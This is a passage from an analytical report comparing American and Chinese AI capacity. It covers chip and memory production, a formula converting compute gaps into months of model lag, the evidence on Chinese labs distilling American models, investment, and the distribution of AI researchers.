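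| Total compute | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The gap in memory shrinks because CXMT is expanding from a very low base. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates, in which the number of wafers CXMT devotes to HBM rises from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Meanwhile, Nvidia moves to much more powerful chips, and Huawei stays three to four years behind. In 2028 Huawei would produce about a million H100-equivalents, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Memory explains most of the gap between the two companies' output in 2026, but by 2028 Huawei's weaker chips matter almost as much.

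The ninefold figure is uncertain because Nvidia has not decided how much memory to put in its next flagship, the Rubin Ultra. Reports range from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte, and Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes. If each chip used more memory, Nvidia could make fewer chips from the same supply, and Huawei's share would be larger. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, Nvidia produces more than 20 times as much compute as Huawei does with Chinese HBM.

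More smuggling would help Huawei but would not close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as Chinese factories supply to it, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11% of Nvidia's. That memory would cost over $40 billion even at a low price, and Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible. Huawei could also put slower memory in more of its chips, as it apparently has with the 950PR, but these chips would be less useful for work that moves a lot of data to and from memory.

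Huawei's main long-term plan is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Two layers hold up to twice as many transistors in the same area, and signals travel shorter distances between them. Huawei is starting with phone processors in 2026 and reports a 54% increase in density for the first one. Its first AI chip with stacked logic is due in 2030. By 2031 Huawei aims to match the density of a process several generations ahead of SMIC's, although its chips would still use more power and cost more than chips made with such a process.

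Stacking logic dies suits China because it can still import most of the machines that align and bond the layers. However, both dies in a stack have to work. At the yields in Epoch AI's example, about half of two-layer stacks of phone dies would work, but only about 1% of stacks of the largest AI dies would. An AI chip also draws hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps ten for a phone processor, so cooling the layers is much harder. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack logic too, from 2028, with much denser dies.

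### The case for a faster catch-up

Huawei can partly make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192 chips through a fast internal network, whereas Nvidia's standard system links 72. This design suits mixture-of-experts models, which contain many specialised parts and use only a few for each piece of text. Spreading the parts over thousands of chips gives the model more memory and reduces each chip's workload.

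In Nvidia's system, though, every chip can communicate with every other at full speed, while distant chips in the SuperPoD share connections that can become congested. Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows the system down. Building large systems also doesn't increase the supply of chips. McGuire calculated that even with very high production, Huawei could make only about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027.

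Comparisons of arithmetic speed may also understate what Chinese chips can do for users, as they do with the H20. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2028 with Chinese HBM to be about 3% of Nvidia's when measured by memory speed, three times the figure for arithmetic speed. At Epoch AI's assumed prices of $20,000 for Huawei's 950DT and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the two chips offer the same memory speed per dollar.

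CXMT could expand faster than expected. It earned $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and its planned factories could double its output to more than 600,000 wafers a month. An HBM packaging plant in Shanghai is due by the end of the year. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* reports that the chip designers T-Head, owned by Alibaba, and Cambricon are already testing the memory and could use it in products in 2027. However, CXMT still needs to greatly increase the share of its HBM stacks that work.

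Epoch AI also considered an optimistic scenario for 2030 in which China's memory makers process 2 million wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That would be only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but four to six times all the compute that ChinaTalk counted as usable by China in April 2026. Epoch AI calls this calculation much rougher than its others. On this estimate, China could have much more compute by 2030 and still be far behind.

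This growth would require enough logic dies as well as memory. Patel and colleagues argue that SMIC can supply the logic dies. They estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and that 20,000 a month would be enough to make millions of Ascend dies. With unlimited HBM, Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. SMIC could also keep expanding, because Japan and the Netherlands often adopt US restrictions on chipmaking machines months late or not at all, and Chinese companies stockpile the machines in the meantime.

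Patel and colleagues want stricter controls on HBM, and their finding supports that policy. But China's behaviour also supports the finding. In trade talks, Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC. However, their forecast for 2026 was too low. They expected Huawei to make fewer than a million Ascend chips without more foreign HBM, partly because they thought slower memory was unsuitable for leading models. If Epoch AI is right about the 950PR, Huawei used slower memory in half its chips.

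SMIC's high factory utilization gives some support to Liang and Li's opposing view that the foundry is the immediate limit. SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to James's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026), and 97.3% in the third, according to The Standard's *SMIC Q3 net profit surges 123pc to US$428.4m*. But these figures cover all of SMIC's factories, most of which make simpler chips, so they are weak evidence about the supply of AI dies. The two views may also apply to different years, since HBM appears to be the tighter limit now, but SMIC's capacity could become the tighter limit as memory production grows and more designers compete for its advanced wafers.

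### Domestic share and total supply

The bank UBS estimates that domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible.

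China could make most of the AI chips it acquires and still have a severe shortage, because the domestic share also rises when imports fall. Suppose China acquires 2.5 million equally powerful processors in a year and 1 million of them are Chinese, a domestic share of 40%. If imports then fall from 1.5 million to 110,000 and Chinese production stays the same, the domestic share rises to 90%, but China gets less than half as many processors as before.

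UBS's forecast and Epoch AI's can both be right, because China's growing production could supply most of its own market and still be small compared with Nvidia's. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei gets 65% of CXMT's HBM in 2028. If other Chinese designers used the rest equally well, total production with Chinese HBM would be around 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That could be 90% of the Chinese market but only about 1.5% of Nvidia's output. Beijing's decision to block Nvidia's H200 raises domestic chips' share of the Chinese market but reduces the total supply. McGuire estimated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more compute than its own factories could produce in a year until at least 2028 or 2029.

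### Electricity

China's large electricity supply makes it easier to use inefficient chips. In the specifications that Blablová and Rahman collected, Huawei's Ascend 910C uses about twice as much energy as Nvidia's B200 for the same amount of arithmetic. Huawei's large systems use still more for the optical connections between racks. This extra demand mainly adds to the cost of a data centre in China, but in a country with scarce power it could prevent a company from building one at all.

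But electricity can't replace missing chips. If each of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 drew 700 watts, like the 910C, they would need about one gigawatt, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor, which China can easily supply. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that energy demand depends on the supply of AI chips, and predicts that the United States will find enough power for its own chips through 2028. China's electricity surplus would become a much greater advantage if it could make tens of millions of chips a year, or if power shortages left American chips idle.

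### Dates for chip independence

Predictions of when China will be able to do without foreign chips differ partly because they refer to different milestones.

| Date | Milestone | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Domestic companies supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors | UBS, cited by Hindustan Times |
| 2029 to 2031 | Langdao Silex sells an EUV light source | The company's target, cited by Jo |
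| 2030 | Huawei releases its first AI chip with stacked logic | Huawei's plan, cited by Epoch AI |
| Early 2030s | China makes AI chips in significant numbers, if enforcement of export controls stays weak | AI Futures Project |
| Late 2030s | China becomes independent in chips, if enforcement is strong and covers key tools and components | AI Futures Project |
| After 2036 | China has a workable EUV machine | Experts cited by Jo |

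China could reach the milestones with the earliest dates while still producing much less compute than the United States. Huawei and Langdao Silex also set their own targets, and both benefit from appearing close to success. AI Futures Project's early-2030s date fits Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, in which Huawei makes chips in large numbers by 2030 but remains far behind Nvidia. Neither forecast has China matching American production by then.

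The gap between AI Futures Project's two dates reflects how much China still depends on foreign equipment. The group expects China to need many years to replace ASML's machines, and thinks stricter controls on tools and components would slow the rest of the industry too. It considers compute decisive because it expects AI to start rapidly accelerating its own development in 2027 or 2028, before China can make enough chips. It agrees that China will be in a strong position if this acceleration starts only in the 2030s.

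## How a shortage of computing power turns into a lag in models

American AI companies have many times as much compute as Chinese ones, yet the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by only about half a year. This is partly because AI progresses so quickly that even a 16-fold shortage of compute should put a country only about a year behind. Chinese labs reduce that lag by learning from the labs ahead of them, though analysts disagree about how much each way of learning contributes.

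### What a shortage of compute holds back

A lab needs compute to train its finished model, to run experiments that show which methods and data work, and to serve users. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. A lab with few chips can still produce a strong model by putting most of them into one run, but it then has fewer left for experiments and users.

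A follower can also get by with fewer experiments. The leader has to find out by trial and error what works. Once it has released a model, other labs know that the result is possible and often have some idea of how to reach it. ChinaTalk calls this advantage "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind another rider. Drafting also makes training materials cheaper. If a follower waits a few months and buys the same practice tasks for a tenth of the price, it can spend the savings elsewhere.

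### From a compute ratio to a number of months

Models improve because developers use more compute and because better methods get more out of it. Effective compute is the product of the two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the ECI, finds that capabilities have risen linearly over time. Effective compute has grown exponentially over the same years, so each tenfold increase seems to produce about the same gain in capability.

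Suppose the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, both use equally good methods, and the frontier's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year. The follower is then level with where the leader was t years ago, where g^t = R. In months:

lag = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

If each year training compute grows fivefold and better methods triple what each unit achieves, g is 15. With R = 16, the lag is about 12 months. Halving the follower's compute again would add only three months, and R would have to exceed 3,000 for the lag to reach three years.

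The result depends heavily on the assumption that the follower's methods are as good as the leader's. If the follower instead uses methods as old as the American models it matches, only the growth in training compute counts, so g falls to 5.

| American compute advantage | Lag with the newest methods (g = 15) | Lag with methods as old as the models (g = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10 months | 16 months |
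| 16 times | 12 months | 21 months |
| 100 times | 20 months | 34 months |

With a 16-fold compute gap, keeping up with the newest methods is therefore worth more than eight months to the follower.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one, while the Institute for Progress puts it at about 16 to one for the top labs. The difference between these estimates changes the expected lag by less than three months. The last row of the table is a rough guide to the lag if China lost all foreign chips and memory, since Huawei's output with Chinese memory may be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028.

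The formula also treats the ratio as fixed. If American training compute kept growing fivefold a year while China's only doubled, each year the ratio would grow by a factor of 2.5 and the lag by about four months. The Institute for Progress expected roughly a doubling for China in 2027, according to Live Trading News' *United States vs China* (2026). That forecast came before the November rule on remote access.

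### The Institute for Progress estimate

According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimated from the historical relationship between compute and capability that a 16-fold compute advantage should give the United States a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that adversarial distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs without the owner's permission, shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington has a similar view. He thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

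The 13 months are close to the result of the simple formula, but the share due to distillation is much less certain. Subtracting the 6.5 months attributed to distillation leaves 6.5, the lag that 80,000 Hours gives for China's best models. Distillation would then explain the whole difference between the predicted and the actual lag, and more efficient designs and other kinds of drafting would contribute nothing, unless the 13 months already allow for them. With a compute ratio of nine to one, the formula predicts a lag of ten months, which would leave only three or four for distillation to explain.

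The Institute for Progress calibrated its estimate partly on experiments that DeepSeek ran with R1. In one, a small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. A small, weak model has a lot to learn from a strong one, so the experiment is a poor guide to how much distillation adds to a large model already near the frontier.

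### The evidence on distillation

Developers have many legitimate uses for distillation, such as making smaller versions of their own models. American labs now add new skills to their models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces whatever succeeds, and this takes a great deal of compute. Distillation is attractive to a follower because a model that trains on the finished solutions can skip much of the trial and error. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) adds that a developer can use a stronger model to clean its training data or to grade the answers of a model in training. Grading matters most on hard tasks, such as rewriting a large program in another language, where the grader has to judge whether the program still works.

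The main allegations come from American AI companies. Toner (2026) cites disclosures by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in its February 2026 disclosure. According to Wildeford and Bearman's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms over five months, 151 million of them from Alibaba. Google described similar activity without naming the companies responsible.

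The US government has made the same accusation. A White House memorandum in April 2026 described industrial-scale campaigns, based mainly in China, to distil American models. The White House later said Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on data taken from American labs, as McGuire recounts in an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR).

China denies extracting capabilities from American models, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusations against Moonshot entirely unfounded, and Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese labs dispute that distillation explains their progress.

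Outsiders can't check the American companies' records, and these companies benefit from restrictions on cheaper competitors. But some evidence comes from China. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) draws on Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that describe how distillation takes place, including adversarial distillation. In AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a former ByteDance researcher said that a shortage of chips and good data had led some labs to distil Claude instead of building their own infrastructure. Chinese models also sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, although they could have learned this from chatbot text on the internet.

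It is therefore fairly clear that Chinese labs distil American models, but much less clear how much they gain. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimated that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. CNAS says that even a third of this total would be orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1, but by these figures it would be eight to 21 times as many. The three companies' shares were also unequal, with MiniMax accounting for about 13 million of the exchanges.

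Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, is more cautious about the effect. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* accepts that distillation can produce large gains in a chosen area, but judges the likely impact of these campaigns to be very mixed. It argues that most distillation is routine processing of existing data, which a lab could do with many different models. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to establish how much distillation contributes before they restrict access to models.

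A direct test of how much distillation helps would be to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS notes that analysts have neither the model nor the data, and that such runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't settle the question. Chinese models come closest to American ones in areas such as coding, where distillation works well, but Chinese companies may concentrate on coding because customers pay for it. CNAS still favours acting now, partly because it thinks these firms would be making a remarkable mistake by distilling if it weren't worthwhile.

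New defences against distillation may provide better evidence. Anthropic says early results suggest that it has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, and Hindustan Times reports that the measures might cost the company 5% to 7% of its revenue. A company that accepts such a loss probably does believe that distillation helps its rivals. If the Institute for Progress is right, new Chinese models should soon fall noticeably further behind. But if they do, it will be hard to tell which restriction was responsible, because the American rule on remote access took effect only weeks after Anthropic described its defences in October. Tom's Hardware cites reports that Z.ai has delayed releases because it has less access to chips and that DeepSeek is struggling with hidden reasoning.

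The defences also protect some skills better than others. A lab can hide the reasoning behind an answer, but it has to show customers the code it sells them. ChinaTalk points out that coding is the skill in which China appears to have gained most from following American labs and is closest to the American frontier.

### Other ways to make up for scarce compute

Epoch AI describes three ways for labs with little compute to become more efficient. They can improve algorithms and data faster than labs with more compute, copy those labs' innovations, or use their models, for example through distillation.

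Chinese labs lead the world in research on efficiency, according to AI Under Heaven, which gives DeepSeek's Multi-head Latent Attention as an example. A language model normally stores a record of everything it has read in a conversation, and this method compresses that record to save memory. In testimony to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Chan attributed China's focus on efficiency partly to its shortage of computing power and capital.

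In the formula, being twice as efficient as American labs would shorten the Chinese labs' lag by about three months, as much as doubling their compute would. To cancel out a 16-fold compute gap, Chinese labs would need methods 16 times as efficient, and American labs would have to be unable to copy them. Neither is likely. Chinese innovations spread to American labs too, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI sees little reason to expect labs with less compute to discover improvements faster, because discovering them takes experiments, which require compute.

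Copying methods that the leader has already tested is easier than developing them, and those methods spread through published papers, blog posts and researchers who change jobs. Espionage and theft may also contribute, though their effect is even harder to measure than that of distillation.

Finally, Chinese labs can use American models as research tools. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) says they do so to speed up their own AI research, and tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, count this help among the capabilities that China derives from the United States. The American model helps to write the code or plan the experiments, and unlike in distillation, its answers need not become training data. The benefit should grow as models get better at research, but so far there is little evidence of how large it is.

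Anthropic claims that if the United States cut off China's illicit access to both compute and models, it might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also cites a study that puts the American compute advantage at 11-fold under tighter controls. At that ratio, the formula gives a lead of just under 11 months if Chinese labs keep up with the newest methods, and about 18 months if their methods lag as far behind as their models. A 24-month lead would therefore require a much larger compute gap or Chinese labs whose methods lag even further.

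### The data question

Qian disputes the common claim that China's large population and extensive surveillance give it a data advantage in frontier models. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, a model learns to predict text, mostly from the public internet. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese. Large Chinese platforms such as WeChat block outside programs from collecting their pages, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with each other. As a result, Chinese and American labs largely pre-train on the same, mostly Western, internet.

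Data is scarcer for post-training, which turns this general model into one that can reason and carry out tasks. This data includes experts' worked solutions and reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated workplaces or sets of problems with a way to check the result. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute will rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share falls from 67% to 7%.

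China's specialised data industry is much less developed than America's, which CNAS argues makes Chinese labs more likely to depend on distillation. They can also buy some of the same environments as American labs, later and for less money. If American suppliers stopped selling to them and the defences against distillation worked, Chinese labs would have to pay experts and build environments themselves. China has enough skilled people to do that, so the data shortage should be easier to fix than the chip shortage.

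### From closing a gap to opening one

If China overtook the United States, its labs would no longer have stronger foreign models to distil or tested foreign methods to copy, both of which now shorten their lag. They would have to run more failed experiments themselves.

Some Chinese executives already worry about relying on imitation. In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told staff that the company would not distil other firms' models. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make it hard to truly surpass the leader. He acknowledged that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind, which suggests that distillation does help in the short term. The decision may also have been political, since The Information reported that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek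 had warned more broadly that China would always be a follower unless it learned to originate as well as imitate.

AI Under Heaven compares China's position with that of the Soviet Union, which copied American microchips exactly and stayed behind. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese labs do original research, and because a model distilled from another can sometimes surpass it. In coding, a lab can distill an American model and then train the new model further with reinforcement learning, using software tests to check its answers. The new model is then no longer limited by what the American one can do. But this reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, so a lab that relied on distillation to save chips would still need many more of them to move ahead.

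A Chinese lead would also help American labs catch up. They could in turn distil Chinese models and, if the weights were public, study and alter them directly. Because they have more compute than their Chinese rivals, they would probably close a gap faster than Chinese labs can today. A lasting Chinese lead would therefore require far more compute, or innovations that American labs couldn't quickly reproduce.

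### Whether AI-driven acceleration would widen the gap

So far, a compute advantage has produced a fairly stable lead, measured in months. That lead could start to compound if AI systems did most AI research, because compute would then provide researchers as well as training runs. Parrack argues that as AI improves, the American compute advantage will increasingly become an advantage in research speed, with more AI researchers running more experiments in parallel. Anthropic expects the leader to find better methods sooner and use them to build models that speed up research further.

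The gap in effective compute is the gap in chips multiplied by the gap in methods. Methods currently spread quickly enough to keep the gap in methods fairly small, but it would grow if AI researchers found improvements faster than other labs could copy them. A fourfold advantage in methods would add about six months to the lag at today's pace of progress.

Secrecy would strengthen this effect, because followers could not distil a lab's best models if it kept them for its own research. Researchers at Chinese labs also suggest that AI systems able to build their own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that labs that rely on distillation will not have, according to Hindustan Times.

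There is little sign so far that the American compute advantage is compounding. Strong compounding should have made the lag grow, but most estimates for 2026 are no larger than Epoch AI's average for the previous three years. However, people did most of the research in those years, so the record is weak evidence about a period in which AI does it. Followers could also benefit from automated research. MiniMax claims that its M2.7 model assisted in its own training, and Chinese labs may keep using American models for research. Each further step in capability also takes several times more compute than the last, which limits how much extra chips can extend the leader's advantage.

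Measuring the lag in months could hide a growing gap. If acceleration doubled the pace of progress, a 16-fold gap in effective compute would equal a lag of six months instead of 12, but the models would differ just as much in ability. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China steals American secrets and model weights and trails by only three to six months through 2028, but it never catches up. The gap in ECI points would be a better guide. If compounding began, American scores should climb faster than Chinese ones, though outsiders would see this late if the leading labs did not release their best models.

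## Money and researchers

American investors and technology companies spend far more on AI than Chinese ones do, but China now employs more of the world's leading AI researchers. The chip shortage limits how much China can gain from either more money or its researchers. Labs that can't buy more computing power have little use for extra money, and their researchers can't test many of their ideas.

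### Investment and capital spending

In the most quoted comparison, Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that private AI investment in 2025 was 23 times as high in the United States as in China. The figures, from the data company Quid, cover venture capital and similar investments in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in March alone was more than three times China's total for the year.

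Large companies pay for much of their AI work out of their own income, and Quid's figures don't cover that spending. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) compares capital spending (on lasting assets such as data centres and chips) and finds a ratio of only five to one.

| Measure | United States | China | What it leaves out | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | Companies' own spending, share sales on stock markets, state funds | Stanford HAI, from Quid |
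| Private investment in generative AI, 2025 | $163.6 billion | $1.5 billion | The same, and all other kinds of AI | Stanford HAI, from Quid |
| Private AI investment, 2013 to 2025 | $757 billion | $132 billion | The same as for 2025 | Stanford HAI, from Quid |
| Share of the world's AI venture capital, 2025 | 75% | 5% | All other funding | OECD, cited by JPMorganChase |
| Capital spending on AI, 2025 | $490 billion | $98 billion | Wages and rented computing power | J.P. Morgan Research, cited by JPMorganChase |

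Much of the gap in private investment is recent. American investment rose by 160% in 2025 and Chinese investment by 32%, but total American investment since 2013 is less than six times China's. Capital spending better shows how much computing power each side is paying for, but it excludes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which make up over a third of their compute by ChinaTalk's count.

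American capital spending is also growing quickly. Chan (2026) told Congress in April, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend $53 billion over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025.

Adding private investment to capital spending would count some money twice. When investors fund OpenAI and OpenAI rents computing power from a cloud company, that company can use the rent to build data centres.

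Most of these comparisons omit Chinese state funding. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that government guidance funds, which aim to earn a return as well as serve state priorities, put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than $8 billion a year. Adding that average to China's private investment in 2025 would reduce the American advantage from 23 to one to about 14 to one. Recent state funding may well be higher, since the average includes many years when AI attracted little money. But even $30 billion of state funding in 2025 would have left a ratio of nearly seven to one.

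The US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, also according to Stanford HAI. Most of this went to purchases and research grants, so it isn't directly comparable with investments by guidance funds. In 2025 China also announced a state venture capital fund for AI and other technologies, with a planned size of $138 billion in total, not per year. Chan describes robots and other physical uses of AI as a key target, so developers of frontier models will probably receive only part of the money.

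### The financing loop

When leading American developers build a better model, it brings in revenue and investment, which pay for the computing power to train a still better one. Around the start of 2026, annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $25 billion at OpenAI and $19 billion at Anthropic, compared with $53 million at the Chinese developer Z.ai. Stanford HAI takes these figures from Epoch AI and treats them as a rough guide, since some come from press reports. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on computing power in 2025, more than all private AI investment in China that year.

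The loop is much weaker for DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, none of which makes a profit, partly because they charge so little. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Chinese models released in early 2026 cost about a tenth as much as leading American ones through an API, which lets customers' software use a model for a fee. At that price, a company has to handle about ten times as much use to earn the same revenue. That use takes scarce computing power, a problem that efficient models only partly solve.

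Open weights also limit revenue, because customers don't have to pay the developer. Chan says American companies earn far more direct revenue from their mostly closed models. According to JPMorganChase, the cost of staying competitive has led some Chinese developers to move away from open weights. Others publish some models and charge for access to their most advanced ones.

The four companies have different sources of income. Graylin reports that Z.ai earns over 60% of its revenue by installing models on business customers' own computers, so those customers provide the chips. MiniMax gets about 70% of its revenue from API sales abroad and has to supply its own chips. DeepSeek published its weights to attract researchers, which brings in no money directly. Moonshot had raised more than a billion dollars by December 2025, according to *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*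 (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), but OpenAI raised 40 times that amount in one round.

With so little revenue, these companies depend on investors, who want to see new models. Ivan Su of the financial-services firm Morningstar told Hindustan Times that "stalling out is an existential risk" for a lab without a profitable business to fall back on.

A stock market listing gives a lab another way to raise money. At its July 2026 value of $65 billion, Z.ai could have raised over $3 billion by issuing new shares worth 5% of the company. That would equal about a quarter of all private AI investment in China in 2025, although Quid's measure of that investment would not include it. But $65 billion is more than a thousand times the annualised revenue that Stanford HAI gives for Z.ai, so the share price depends on what investors expect from its future models. If a chip shortage delayed those models, the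 share price would probably fall when Z.ai most needed money.

Chinese AI companies are finding it harder to raise money from foreign investors. The United States restricts American investment in Chinese AI and chip companies, and JPMorganChase cites reports that Beijing is preparing its own limits on foreign investment in AI. Beijing has already ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up whose founders had moved to Singapore, and barred the founders from leaving China. Chinese start-ups will therefore rely more on domestic investors and state funds.

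### Whether money is the main constraint

Chan describes Chinese start-ups as short of both chips and capital. For the country as a whole, chip supply is the tighter limit. Huawei will probably make 1.5 million chips in 2026. If they all cost $20,000, the price Epoch AI assumes for the new Ascend 950DT, the total would be $30 billion, less than a third of what Chinese companies spent on AI assets in 2025. With supply fixed in the short run, more money would mainly push up prices.

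Money still affects which companies get the chips. A start-up has to bid against much richer companies such as Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Over several years, investment in new chip and memory factories can also increase the supply.

If Chinese companies could buy any chip they wanted, money would probably become the main constraint. The formula that converts a compute ratio into months gives a lag of about seven months at a spending ratio of five to one, compared with 10 to 12 months for the present American compute advantage of between nine and 16 to one. So on current spending, ending all chip controls would shorten China's expected lag by only three to five months. Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips, though. JPMorganChase attributes the gap in capital partly to the greater American emphasis on expensive frontier models and partly to a larger supply of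 money.

The controls also reduce how much computing power Chinese money buys. AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that they make it about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. At that rate, China's $98 billion would buy what about $61 billion buys in the United States. A five-to-one gap in spending would then become an eight-to-one gap in computing power. That is close to Parrack's estimate of nine to one, though both estimates are rough.

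American spending could also fall. JPMorganChase notes that AI capital spending exceeds AI revenue in both countries, and that the American advantage depends on investors' confidence that the money will pay off. It considers current borrowing manageable. If investors lost that confidence, the spending gap would narrow even if China spent no more.

### Where the leading researchers work

Most studies of AI talent count researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and use the country of a researcher's first degree as a rough measure of origin. In a 2025 study, Sheehan and Zhuang revisited a sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference. Of these, 100 had studied in China as undergraduates and were at American institutions in 2019. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

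Because the sample has only 100 people, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 92%. The larger limitation is that everyone in it had already reached the United States by 2019. The result is good evidence that established researchers tend to stay, but it doesn't measure how many younger ones now choose to come.

*Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a September 2026 Carnegie Endowment study by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, covers the newer generation. It compares 10,280 authors from the 2025 conference, about 40% of the total, with a smaller sample from 2022.

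| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 27% | 41% |
| First degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Share of those with a Chinese first degree who work in China | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers in the US for each US-origin researcher in China | 46 | 30 |

China's share of researchers has grown because it educates more of them and more of its graduates stay. The United States still gains from migration. It employs 2,145 more researchers in the sample than it educated as undergraduates, while China employs 1,729 fewer than it educated.

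The Economist separately counted more than 4,000 authors from the same conference. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that The Economist's count placed about 37% of top researchers in China, slightly below Ma and Yang's figure. The count also found that the share of Chinese researchers who return from abroad rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025, according to *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* in the Vietnamese outlet VnEconomy. This is compatible with 87 of 100 staying, because those 100 were already established in America, so the group would not include people who returned soon after a foreign degree.

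Counting conference authors probably understates American strength in frontier models. Chan says American AI companies have become less willing to share their best research, while Chinese labs usually publish detailed reports with their models. According to figures from the data company Digital Science, cited by VnEconomy, China's researchers are younger, and 47% are still students, compared with 30% in Western countries.

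### Chinese researchers in American labs

American AI depends heavily on people educated in China. Three estimates put their share of top researchers at American organisations above a third, but disagree about whether it is rising. A Paulson Institute study, cited in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, put it at 38% in 2022. Qian gives 35.7% for 2025, while Ma and Yang find that the share rose by four percentage points after 2022, which would put it at about 42% if they started from the same figure.

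Qian argues that a few famous returnees have given a misleading impression of a brain drain. The best known are Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot, and Tencent's Yao Shunyu. Others have left China, including Kaiming He, who co-wrote one of the most influential papers in AI at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing and is now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Google DeepMind.

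Qian is right about the numbers, but a few researchers can still make a large difference. Of the ten in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who returned to China, two founded start-ups and two took leading positions at large technology companies. One of the ten was Yang, whose company later released Kimi K3.

Working conditions mostly favour American labs. Qian says Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth of what American labs offer, and that scarce computing power leaves researchers less free to try new ideas. But Ma says Chinese pay is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026). Both could be right if the leading American labs pay much more than other Silicon Valley employers. A Shanghai investor quoted by Hindustan Times fears that engineers will leave China for places with more computing power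 if the shortage gets worse.

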